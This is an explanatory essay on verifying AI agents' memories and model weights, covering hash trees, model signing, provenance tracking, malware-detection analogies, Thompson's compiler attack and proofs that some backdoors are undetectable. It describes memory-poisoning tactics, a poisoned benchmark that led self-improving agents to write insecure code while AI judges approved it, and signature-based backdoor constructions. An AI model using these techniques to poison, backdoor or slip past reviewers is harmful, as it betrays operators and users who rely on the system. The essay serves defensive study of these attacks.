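Keeping a second full copy of everything takes a lot of storage, so most integrity checks compare short summaries of the data. A simple checksum, such as the sum of all the numbers in a file, catches many accidental errors. But an attacker can raise one number and lower another by the same amount, which leaves the sum unchanged. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, typically 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Flipping one bit of a model's weights produces a completely different hash.

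A single hash for a whole memory is inconvenient. To check the supplier line, a system would have to read all 100,000 entries and hash them again. A hash tree avoids this by hashing each entry, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until only one hash, the root, remains. With four entries,

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

where H is the hash function and hᵢ is the hash of entry i. To check entry 3, a program hashes it, combines the result with h₄, combines that with H(h₁, h₂), and compares the final value with the root. A tree for 100,000 entries has 17 levels above the entries, so checking one entry takes 17 other hashes, or 544 bytes. If the agent legitimately changes an entry, the program only has to recompute the hashes on the path from that entry to the root.

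### A small trusted store for a large untrusted one

In this scheme, only the root has to be stored safely. In *Checking the correctness of memories*, Blum, Evans and colleagues (1991) studied the general problem of using a small reliable memory to check a large one that an adversary controls. Their memory checker is a program that handles every storage and retrieval request between the user and the large memory. When the user retrieves an entry, the checker must either return what the user last stored there or report a fault, with only a small probability of error.

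Signing each entry separately would not be enough, because an adversary could replay old data. Suppose the firm approves a supplier in April and withdraws the approval in May, and the adversary then restores the April entry. The entry is genuine, so its signature is still valid, but it no longer matches the current root. Dwork, Naor and colleagues note in *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?* that every solution they know of uses a tree to prevent such replays.

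The cost is extra reads and writes, whose number grows with the logarithm of the memory's size. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa (2024), in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, proved that no checker can do much better. If the large memory has size n, the trusted store has p bits, and each request takes q accesses to the large memory, then

p ≥ n / (log n)^O(q)

where O(q) means at most a constant times q. If q is very small, the trusted store must be nearly as large as the memory it protects, which defeats the purpose.

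A designer can still choose whether reads or writes need more accesses. Dwork and colleagues describe checkers that need about log_d n accesses for the more frequent operation and d times as many for the other, for any chosen base d. An agent that reads its notes much more often than it changes them could use d = 10. With 100,000 entries, a read would then take roughly 5 accesses and a write roughly 50, ignoring constant factors. An offline checker needs even fewer, a constant average number per request, but it reports only after a batch of requests that something in the batch was wrong, and by then the purchasing agent may have paid the supplier.

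The adversary must not be able to change the root, because anyone who can change it can alter the memory and then store a matching root. The root does not have to be secret, and Boyle and colleagues give a construction in which the adversary may read everything in the trusted store. If entries are signed, the signing key must be kept secret. The adversary must also be unable to change the checking program, since an altered checker could approve anything.

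Even with all of this in place, the checker guarantees only that the agent gets back what it last stored. It stops an intruder who edits the files directly, unless the intruder can also send requests in the agent's name. It would not stop most of the memory poisoning described so far, in which the agent itself writes the false entry.

### Signed models

A model's user often has no trusted copy of the correct hash. A digital signature solves this by letting the publisher send the hash with the file. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, that does this for models of any size and format. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains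 that the software lists every file in a model's folder with its hash.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. But signatures protect only users who check them, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators still have to set up this check by hand when they download a model to run it.

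Signatures often cover too little of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined releases in which the publisher signs the weights but not the accompanying templates and configuration files. These files affect the text that reaches the model, so an attacker can change the system's behaviour without touching the weights. Signing the whole package and checking it whenever the model runs would have prevented the paper's attack, but publishers on open platforms rarely do this.

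Signatures also don't protect against stolen publisher credentials. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, points out that when a software registry signs what its users upload, a release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a real one.

A signature also applies only to the exact file the publisher signed. Anyone who fine-tunes or compresses the model creates a new file, which needs its own signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that even a minor update currently requires measuring the whole model again. Where no records exist, software can sometimes infer a model's ancestry. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a program that compares two models' structure and weights to determine whether they have a common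 origin. This comparison can expose a false claim that somebody trained a model from scratch, but it can't show that a model has no backdoor, because a backdoored copy has the same ancestry as a clean one.

### Poisoned before signing, changed by learning

A model that was already corrupt when its publisher signed it passes every later check of the signature. Nesbitt (2026) writes in *Signing is for the bad days* that a stored hash can't show whether the bytes "were ever the right bytes". Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to create a backdoor. A developer whose training data contained those documents could sign the model in good faith, and the signature would prove that users had received the backdoored version unaltered.

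A record of how the publisher built the model can narrow this gap by naming the training program and the data. But *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* reports that current methods cannot efficiently bind records about training data to the resulting model. Even a complete record would help only if somebody examined the data, and some poisoned data looks harmless.

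Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check where a model came from before testing how it behaves, and to record a missing signature as an open risk. According to Help Net Security, they write in a joint paper that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A signature identifies the file but doesn't show how it behaves, so a company needs both. The signature also makes the tests more useful, because results for one copy then apply to every copy with the same hash.

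An agent's memory, by contrast, is supposed to change. If the purchasing agent saves something in every session, the root of its hash tree is different every evening even when nothing has been corrupted. The system could allow only additions, which would make any change to an old entry suspicious. But many memory systems merge, update and summarize entries. In such a system, a hash can show that an entry changed but not whether the change was justified.

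### Recording where an entry came from

To judge a legitimate-looking change, a reviewer needs to know what caused it. Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and what it was derived from. For the supplier line and two later notes, it might look like this:

| Entry | Source | Date | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: The firm has approved this supplier | Supplier's website | 3 March | – |
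| B: Four orders placed without problems | Agent | 28 April | A |
| C: This supplier is approved and reliable | Agent | 30 April | A and B |

The last column shows that the agent placed the orders because of A, and that the only source for the approval is the supplier's own website. Without that column, B and C look like independent support for A. The four orders are evidence that the goods arrived, but not that anyone vetted the supplier.

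The system can also use these records to limit what an entry may affect. Suppose it assigns trust level 3 to the purchasing office, 2 to established business partners and 1 to websites. A new entry gets the lowest level among the entries and texts it draws on:

t(new) = min(t₁, t₂, …, t_k)

Each action then requires a minimum level. The agent might use a level 1 entry to find a phone number but need a level 3 entry to skip vetting. Entry C stays at level 1 however often the agent repeats it, so it can't authorise an order. The agent can still store and use the supplier's claim, so the rule, unlike a content filter, doesn't depend on recognising falsehoods by their wording.

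Software outside the model has to assign the levels and enforce the limits. MPBench, the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, gives some indication of what happens when the model sees a label but nothing enforces it. In its email, Slack and web-browsing tasks, the malicious content came in a block marked as external data, and the agent had instructions to treat it as untrusted. Across the whole benchmark, attackers still got their entries into memory 34% of the time on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. These averages include tasks without such blocks, and the researchers didn't repeat the test with the labels removed. The labels may therefore have helped somewhat, but they clearly did not prevent the attacks.

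Records of origin also need protection because they can be made up, as any agent could have done with the lists of supposed carriers in the virus chain. If the agent can edit the source column, a misled agent may enter "purchasing office" next to a claim from a website. The system should therefore fill in that column itself, based on where each text arrived, and include the column in the hash tree.

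The taking of the lowest level can make an agent much less useful. If a share u of the agent's material has low trust, and an entry draws on k independent items, the probability that the entry keeps a high level is

(1 − u)^k

If one item in ten is low-trust and each entry draws on 20 items, only about 12% of entries will have no low-trust source. Most of the agent's notes would then have too low a trust level to authorise anything important, and a person would have to approve many routine actions. An attacker could hide a false claim among genuine ones if, to avoid this, each entry were given the average trust level of its sources.

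Gao and colleagues tested two cruder trust rules. Ranking entries by source helped mainly against joint attacks, and rejecting every new entry also blocked genuine updates. Limiting particular actions should be less disruptive than a total ban on new entries, because the agent keeps the information and loses only some of its uses. The difference depends on how many of the agent's tasks require acting on information from outside the firm.

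An entry can have a correct record of origin and still be false, because the purchasing office can make a mistake and an attacker who takes over its email account gets the same level of trust. In an interview with Help Net Security, Idan Habler of Cisco recommends giving memory entries expiry dates and requiring explicit authorisation for them, as companies do for passwords and user accounts. An expiry date limits how long a wrong entry from a trusted source can do damage, but correct entries also expire and have to be confirmed again.

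### Summaries that mix sources

Summarising can destroy the record of origin, because it merges the user's messages, web pages and old notes into a few sentences. The system can record that the agent wrote the summary on 30 April, but it may no longer have a record of which text each sentence came from. Habler calls the mixing of untrusted with trusted data "trust laundering".

Some agents condense their memory often. HERMES does so when its memory reaches 2,200 characters, roughly a page of text. Dash and colleagues found that the instructions for this step typically don't include separating trusted from untrusted sources, and that models treat repetition as a sign of importance. An attacker can therefore place the same claim in several documents in different words. If the purchasing agent reads three such documents, its summary may present the claim as well established, although one person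 wrote all three. The attacker can also adjust the length of the documents so that the memory fills up while they are still in the context.

Giving the whole summary the lowest trust level of its sources is safe, but one web page among 20 messages from the purchasing office would then make the summary useless for approving suppliers. Asking the model to name a source for each sentence would preserve more information, but Dash and colleagues list failure to attribute content to its source as an inherent weakness of language models. A wrong label could be worse than none, because the system would treat a website's claim as if it came from the purchasing office.

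A system could instead have the model summarise the sources at each trust level separately. The software has a record of where each text came from before the model reads it, so it can label each summary without relying on the model. Each summary would need its own context. If the supplier's web page is still in the context while the model summarises the office's messages, the page can influence a summary that the system will label as coming from the office. Separate summaries also take more computation and lose connections between sources, such as a contradiction between the supplier's website and the office's list. The system could also keep the original texts so that a reviewer can trace a doubtful sentence. Dash and colleagues recommend tracking origins and filtering summaries by source, but they did not test either measure.

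## Antivirus methods and the problem of an infected checker

A hash can show that an entry has changed, and a record of origin can show that it came from a website, but antivirus software inspects the content itself. *FDM* (2026), a guide to designing malware detectors, describes three main methods: matching known signatures, looking for suspicious features, and watching what a program does. All three have counterparts for an agent's memory or a model's weights.

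### Known signatures

A signature is a pattern that identifies a known malicious program. The simplest is a hash of the whole file, which a scanner looks up in a list. This check is quick and its matches are rarely wrong, but it fails if the file changes slightly, as *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) points out. Scanners therefore also search for distinctive strings inside a file, as *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations in Online Malware Detection* (2025) describes. These strings still match if other parts of the file change.

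Neither kind of signature is much use against a false memory, because an attacker can reword the memory without changing its effect. For this reason, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against blocking known bad phrases.

Signatures still work on exact copies, such as a mind virus that agents repeat word for word or an add-on that many of them install. OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, uses signatures to screen skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent a task. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes the process. ClawHub first looks up a skill's hash with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. If the hash is unknown, an AI tool analyses the whole skill. ClawHub approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones, and rescans everything daily.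 OpenClaw concedes that a skill with harmful instructions in ordinary language won't trigger a virus signature.

Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two installed conventional malware that steals data from Macs. A third had a file size inflated beyond the scanners' limits. The last two made money for their authors through the agents' own actions. Three of the five used conventional malware or a conventional trick, so the AI analysis had not made up for the weaknesses of ordinary scanning, though five cases don't give a miss rate.

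### Suspicious features and test runs

A heuristic scanner looks for features that malware tends to have, so it can catch variants that nobody has catalogued. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), a dissertation on corrupted compilers, gives examples such as a built-in value that looks like a password, or network access in a program that doesn't need it. The filters that score memory entries for risk and Microsoft's trigger scanner for weights are also heuristic. Wheeler notes that an attacker can run the same tools and revise the code until none of them flags it. Rahman and Kim's attacker used this method against a memory filter.

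Heuristics for programs have an advantage over memory filters because some software, such as a database, can separate commands from data. A customer who types a command into a web form can sometimes get the database to run it, an attack called SQL injection, but programmers can prevent this by marking the form's contents as data. David C points out that language models lack this separation. An inspector therefore can't limit the search to entries that look like instructions, since a plain statement such as "The trade fair vets its exhibitors" could change whom the agent pays. Weights have no clean division either, because the same numbers help the model recall facts and choose actions.

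The third method runs the program in a sandbox, where it can do no damage, and watches what it does. *FDM* calls this the most flexible method for unfamiliar malware, but says it takes more computing power and may raise more false alarms, because legitimate software can also behave oddly. The Android study, however, reports fewer false alarms from sandboxing than from examining files without running them. The number of false alarms probably depends on how much odd behaviour the scanner allows.

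Sandboxes often miss logic bombs, which act only under a certain condition. Wheeler recounts that Timothy Lloyd planted six lines of code at his employer, Omega Engineering. On 31 July 1996, the code erased the company's contracts and manufacturing software. A test run in June would probably have shown nothing. Some malware also detects that it is running in a virtual machine and changes its behaviour.

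An inspector could test the purchasing agent this way by giving a copy of it the same notes and a fake payment system, then placing orders. If a harmful entry takes effect in a share p of tasks, the inspector needs about 3/p random tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An entry that takes effect in one task in 200 would require about 600 tests. The inspector also has to recognise the harm, which may be difficult if the order arrives on time and only the price is slightly too high. Cohen proved that no procedure detects every virus, so even combining all three methods cannot guarantee that the inspector finds every harmful entry.

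### Rootkits and the view from outside

A rootkit is a program that falsifies the information a scanner receives about the machine. Most programs get lists of files and running programs from the operating system instead of reading the disk directly. Wang and Beck (2005), in *Fast User-Mode Rootkit Scanner for the Enterprise*, explain that a rootkit can intercept these requests and remove selected entries from the results. An antivirus program then checks every file on the list it receives, finds nothing, and reports that the machine is clean. Signatures help little because a rootkit can hide any set of tools, and each intruder may use a different set.

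Microsoft researchers, including Wang, had earlier proposed a method called GhostBuster, which turns the hiding against the rootkit:

1. List the files from inside the running system. Call this list L, for "the lie".
2. Restart the machine from a clean CD and list the files on the same disk. Call this list T, for "the truth". The rootkit is not running, so it can't remove anything.
3. Take everything that is in T but not in L. These are the hidden files.

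Restarting every machine in a large company is impractical, so Wang and Beck built a second tool that works inside the running system. It gets its trusted list by calling the core of the operating system directly, below the level where most rootkits intercept requests. It found all seven hiding programs they tested in the laboratory, and they deployed it on more than 200,000 machines. The tool can't detect rootkits that operate in the core itself, because these can falsify both lists. One large support organisation's figures suggested that simpler rootkits, which operate outside the core, made up over 90% of reported cases in companies.

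Unlike an integrity check, GhostBuster compares two views of a system at the same moment. It raises few false alarms because legitimate programs rarely hide. But it catches only content that hides, so the best way to evade it is not to try to hide, as an early Microsoft page on the method, *Strider GhostBuster*, points out.

A company could apply the same comparison to the purchasing agent by asking it for everything in its notes about a supplier, searching the files with ordinary software, and looking for differences. This would reveal an entry with an instruction to keep it secret, or one that the agent's own search never returns. It would produce more false alarms than comparing lists of files, because models also leave things out by accident. It would also miss the supplier line, which would be in both lists because nobody has tried to hide it.

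Checking a model's weights from outside has another drawback, which Jiang, Wang and Xu describe for ordinary computers. A checker outside the machine is hard to tamper with, but it has access only to raw bytes and must work out which of them are files or running programs. Similarly, someone who copies a model's weights to a trusted computer gets every number exactly, but gets no list of beliefs to compare with the model's own account. To find out what the model would answer, the inspector has to run it, and the answer then comes from the suspect weights.

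### Thompson's compiler

The clean CD in GhostBuster is trustworthy only if the tools that produced it were. Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes how one such tool, a compiler, could pass on a flaw indefinitely. A compiler translates source code, which people write and read, into an executable that the machine runs. Compilers are often written in the language they translate, so each version compiles the next.

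The attack builds on two harmless facts. First, a quine, a program that prints its own source code, can include any extra text in that code. Second, a compiler's executable can contain information that is no longer in its source. Thompson's example is the vertical tab, a character that programmers write as \v and machines store as the number 11. To add this symbol to a compiler, a programmer writes "\v means 11" in its source, compiles it once, and then changes the line to "\v means \v". The new source compiles correctly because the existing executable supplies the number, and each new executable supplies it to the next.

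Thompson used this to plant a backdoor:

1. He altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed.
2. He added a second alteration, which recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both alterations into the result.
3. He compiled this version and installed the executable.
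4. He deleted both alterations from the source.

After that, anyone who compiled the clean source with the installed compiler got a corrupted compiler, which then produced a corrupted login program. Reading the source could not reveal this attack, though it does work against ordinary backdoors. Wheeler gives the example of the InterBase database, which had contained a secret account since about 1994. Outside developers found the account less than six months after the database's owner published the source in 2000.

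Thompson credits the idea to an Air Force report, which Wheeler identifies as a 1974 study by Karger and Schell. Wheeler adds that Thompson altered the disassembler, the program a suspicious colleague would have used to inspect the executable. According to Wheeler, another group at Bell Labs used the compiler and never detected the attack, but *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes online, claims that someone noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. Attackers later used infected compilers outside the laboratory. In 2009, researchers found Induc, a virus that modified Delphi compilers so that they infected every program they produced.

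### Wheeler's second compiler

Wheeler's answer to Thompson is called diverse double-compiling, and it requires a second compiler that the inspector has reason to trust. Let c(s, X) be the executable that results from compiling source s with compiler X. Suppose a supplier publishes a compiler A with its source s and says that A compiled itself, so that

A = c(s, A)

The inspector first confirms this, then uses the trusted compiler T:

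1. Compile the source with T, which gives B = c(s, T).
2. Compile the same source with B, which gives C = c(s, B).
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B is usually very different from A, because different compilers translate the same source in different ways. But if A has not been tampered with, both A and B do what s specifies, so they produce the same output from the same input. C, which is c(s, B), is then identical to c(s, A), which is A. If A contains Thompson's alterations, it copies them into any compiler it produces, but B doesn't contain them, so C differs from A.

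Wheeler gives a formal proof and demonstrates the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large and widely used C compiler, and a corrupted compiler, which the method detected. The compiler that s describes has to be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same input. Otherwise, uncorrupted compilers may also fail the comparison. T can be slow, produce slow programs and contain flaws, as long as none of them affects these compilations. Using T for everything would avoid the comparison, but an attacker would then have to corrupt only T, rather than both T and the compiler being checked, as diverse double-compiling requires.

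The method does not show that A is harmless. It shows that A matches its source, which someone still has to read.

Diverse double-compiling also depends on the second compiler not sharing the corruption of the compiler being checked, and an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson suggests that separate development doesn't guarantee this. They had programmers work separately to write programs to the same specification, then ran the programs on a million test inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. Wheeler replies that two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same self-copying backdoor by accident, much less likely than two programmers are to misread the same difficult passage. He adds that the comparison uses only the source code in question, not a million different inputs. His argument is convincing for compilers, but an AI checker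 has to judge varied and ambiguous material, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

### A sincere audit by an altered judge

The purchasing agent's notes influence how it audits them, so it can sincerely approve a false entry. For example, the notes may contain the line about the approved supplier and a second entry stating that suppliers from a certain trade fair need no vetting because the organisers have already checked them. In the audit, the agent lists both entries, explains how one supports the other, and approves them. It has not hidden or lied about anything, so a comparison like GhostBuster's would find no difference. Better introspection would not help either, because the agent would accurately report that it considers the entries sound.

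Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the mind virus that Papadopoulos and colleagues had put in its start-up file, but that text conflicted with standards in the model's weights. An entry about trade fairs conflicts only with the firm's own policy.

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested a version of Thompson's attack on coding agents that improve themselves. Such an agent attempts a set of programming tasks, called a benchmark, and then rewrites its own instructions or tools to score better, without changing the model's weights. The attacker controls only the benchmark and aims to make later versions of the agent write insecure code on other tasks. In the main experiment, the flaw was connecting to websites without checking their certificates, which lets someone in between read or alter the traffic.

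The researchers tried three agents from published research. Two of them, SICA and Hyperagents, were vulnerable without any changes to their instructions. After a few rounds on the poisoned benchmark, both wrote insecure code in 30 out of 30 attempts at ordinary tasks, compared with none after the same number of rounds on a clean benchmark. The third agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, had instructions that discouraged improvements tailored to the benchmark, and the attack worked only after the researchers changed those instructions. Even then, it succeeded with Qwen3.5-397B but not with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Sonnet wrote the insecure code when it ran the other two agents. The researchers also tried to plant other flaws, but several of these attempts failed or worked only partly.

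In SICA, a committee of three language-model judges reviews every change before the agent adopts it. In the runs with Qwen, all three judges endorsed making the insecure behaviour unconditional. They raised objections about complexity and testing, but not about security. In the run with Sonnet, the part of the agent that proposes changes called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it. The committee asked only for simpler wording, and the flaw remained.

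Nobody had tampered with these judges. Their instructions were to improve the agent's performance and didn't mention security, and the flaw did improve performance on the poisoned benchmark. The result therefore shows how a reviewer with the same goal as the agent can approve a flaw. This is a simpler problem than a memory that rewrites the reviewer's standards, and it is easier to fix, at least in principle, because someone can change the reviewer's instructions.

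### A clean copy, a different model, an outside record

One proposed remedy is to audit the agent's notes with a clean copy of the model, which starts with none of them in its context. This removes any influence the notes had before the audit. But the copy has to read the notes to judge them, and they may then persuade it as they persuaded the original.

Roesner and Kohno tried something similar. They added a security reviewer to SICA's committee, ran it on the same model as the agent, and instructed it to veto insecure changes. In the first round, the reviewer flagged that the change appeared to weaken security, but approved it on the grounds that this was acceptable in a test environment. The agent then wrote insecure code in half of the ordinary tasks. In the next round, the reviewer blocked the unconditional version, and all the resulting code was safe. This was a single experiment, but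 it suggests that a reviewer with the right instructions helps but is not reliable.

Asking the same model several times helps less than it seems to. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) observes that each repeated check works only from the context available at that step, and that the model can't know whether this context is complete. Suppose that every copy misses a share c of the bad entries because of a common fault, and that each copy misses any other bad entry with probability q, independently of the rest. The probability that k copies all miss a bad entry is

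c + (1 − c)qᵏ

With c at 10% and q at 20%, a single check misses 28% of bad entries. If the errors were fully independent, five checks would all miss only 0.17%. With the common fault, all five miss about 10%, and adding more checks barely helps. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, describes the extreme case, in which one compromised model runs all the redundant checkers. Their errors then coincide almost completely, so redundancy no longer helps.

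*AgentCity* recommends using models from several providers, which should reduce c. The size of the reduction depends on what the models have in common. Many developers train on text from the public web, so the same few hundred poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in several models. Developers also train models on text written by other models. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors in this way, and that methods for auditing training data remain underdeveloped. If the checker and the agent share a base model, subliminal learning could also pass a trait from one to the other.

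Two models can also make the same error without any fault in their training if they work from the same bad material. Qwen and Sonnet, which come from different companies, both produced the certificate flaw from the same poisoned benchmark. Diverse double-compiling would not have caught this, because the fault was in the equivalent of the source code, not in the compiler.

The bit-by-bit comparison doesn't carry over well either. A company could give a second model the original emails and web pages, have it write its own notes, and compare them with the first model's. But two uncorrupted models will summarise the same email in different words, so someone has to decide whether a difference matters. If a language model decides, it too needs checking. The comparison works better for narrow questions with a definite answer, such as whether the purchasing office has approved a supplier, because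 ordinary software can compare the models' answers.

An ordinary program can compare an agent's notes with a fixed outside record, such as the purchasing office's list of approved suppliers, without asking a model for its opinion. Similarly, Roesner and Kohno point out that standard code-scanning tools would easily have spotted their certificate flaw, which the reviewers had let through. However, such a check can only catch faults that the record covers. The researchers took one contaminated version of each agent and let it continue improving itself on four benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 attempts at ordinary tasks then contained the flaw.

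| Benchmark for further improvement | Darwin Gödel Machine (changed instructions) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned one | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| A clean version of it | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with an added certificate task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| One designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The general benchmark failed even though it included a task on certificates. The agents used the insecure code when a task mentioned HTTPS, the secure web protocol. The certificate task didn't mention it, so they passed about half the time without changing. Only the last benchmark worked, and the researchers had designed it with full knowledge of the flaw. Even with that benchmark, only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA kept a conditional version, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its insecure tool alongside a new, safe one.

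Unlike Thompson's compiler, these agents did not put the flaw back after someone removed it. The flaw lasted because it did not affect their results on most tests, since code without the certificate check works normally on a genuine website. A false entry in the purchasing agent's notes could last for the same reason if the firm judges the agent only by whether the parts arrive.

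## Proofs that some corruption cannot be found by inspection

The reviewers in Roesner and Kohno's experiment missed a flaw that a better test would have caught. But computer scientists have proved in several settings that some corruption escapes every test of a certain kind. What these proofs mean for an AI system depends on their assumptions about the attacker and the inspector.

### A program that consults its own detector

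The oldest result concerns computer viruses. Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and gives the right answer, "virus" if the program infects others and "clean" if it doesn't. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, shows that D cannot exist, by describing a program C that works as follows:

1. Run D on C itself.
2. If D answers "clean", infect another program.
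3. If D answers "virus", infect nothing.

C can run D on its own code because a program can reproduce its own source code, as quines do. If D labels C "clean", C infects another program, and if D labels it "virus", C infects nothing, so D is wrong either way. The proof does not depend on how D works, so it applies to a signature scanner, a heuristic scanner or an AI model that reads code.

Watching programs run does not solve the problem either. A compiler counts as a virus under Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself, but whether it does that depends on its input. To predict its behaviour, an observer would have to judge the input by its appearance, which is the original problem.

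The same construction works against an agent that can run its own memory checker. A note could tell the agent to run the checker on the note, and to skip vetting a supplier only if the checker approves. The checker is wrong whichever answer it gives, but only approval can harm the firm, because the agent then skips the vetting. If the checker rejects the note, the agent ignores it and the firm loses nothing.

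A detector that sometimes errs is therefore still possible and may be good enough. Cohen notes that someone can write a scanner for any particular virus, even if the attacker can then alter the virus to evade it, and concludes that every infection can be detected. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis cites later work by Chess and White on viruses that no algorithm can detect without error. But some of those errors can be false alarms, since a detector that flags every program as a virus will not miss any.

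Cohen suggests accepting a detector that flags some clean programs and misses some viruses. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) likewise writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice.

### Finite systems and the satisfiability problem

Cohen's proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it receives no new input, it must repeat a state within 2ⁿ steps and then loop. An inspector could in principle run it that long and learn everything it will ever do. But a kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, so the inspector would never finish.

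A neural network of fixed size is simpler because it performs a fixed number of calculations on each input and then stops. The inspector could check whether any input produces a bad output by trying them all, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, so the inspector needs a shortcut.

A shortcut that works for every network probably doesn't exist, because this question contains the satisfiability problem. That problem asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Take one of Spinellis's examples:

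(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀

Two artificial neurons can compute this formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The first neuron fires if x₀ + x₁ is greater than 0.5. The second fires if the first neuron's output minus x₀ is greater than 0.5. Suppose the bad output is the second neuron firing.

| x₀ | x₁ | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
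| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One input in four triggers the bad output. A longer formula of this type needs one neuron for each part in brackets, plus a last neuron that fires only if all the others do. The network stays small, but each new variable doubles the number of rows in the table. With 300 variables, the table has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows.

A fast method that worked for every network would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have resisted decades of work. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The argument also covers more complicated logic, because *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) shows how to convert any Boolean circuit, a system of "and", "or" and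 "not" gates, into a neural network and back.

Spinellis used the satisfiability problem to prove a similar result about viruses of limited length. Each generation of his virus tries one combination of true and false values for the variables in a formula. Once a combination makes the formula true, the virus's descendants carry a mark. A detector that could always tell quickly whether a marked program descends from the original virus could also tell quickly whether the formula has a solution. However, Spinellis notes that a fast scanner could flag every program of this form, whether or not its formula has a solution. Users would probably tolerate the few false alarms.

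NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. Many individual formulas are easy to solve, and a typical trained network might be easy to inspect too. To hide a backdoor reliably, an attacker needs a network whose trigger they already know but which is hard for everyone else to find. Cryptography provides problems of this kind.

### A backdoor that needs a signature

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly wants to charge applicants for telling them which minor details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan. This backdoor lets the company adapt the change to each application instead of using one fixed trigger phrase.

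The formal definition uses three procedures. Train is the honest training method, and Backdoor is a dishonest one that produces a model and a secret key. Activate uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell apart models made by Backdoor and models made by Train much better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

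This definition comes in two strengths. In the black-box version, the inspector can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. In the white-box version, the inspector also has a complete description of the model, including its weights.

A simple backdoor might check whether the last digits of an application contain a password. Testers would almost never guess a long password, but anyone could find it by reading the model's description. Goldwasser and colleagues use a digital signature instead. A check that runs alongside the original model treats one part of each input as a message and another as a possible signature, and it overrides the model's answer only if the signature is valid. The check uses only the public key, so the private key that produces signatures appears nowhere in the model.

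The proof shows that a tester who could find an input on which the original and altered models differ could also break the signature scheme. Any such input contains a valid signature, which the tester would have made without the private key. The altered model's answers would not help the tester do this, because anyone with the original model and the public key could compute them. Secure signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers generally accept that there are. The result applies to any model, however the company trained it.

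Reading the weights could reveal the signature check, which an honest loan model has no reason to contain, so the tester might recognise the backdoor. Finding a trigger that activates it would still require forging a signature.

### Hidden patterns in random weights

To hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues restrict themselves to particular training methods. Their main example, random Fourier features, produces a network with one hidden layer. The first-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes, and training only determines how to combine the results. The decision is the sign of

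Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets wᵢ.

The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks like the normal one but has a hidden regularity set by a secret vector k. Adding k to any input shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this flips the sign of every term and reverses the decision.

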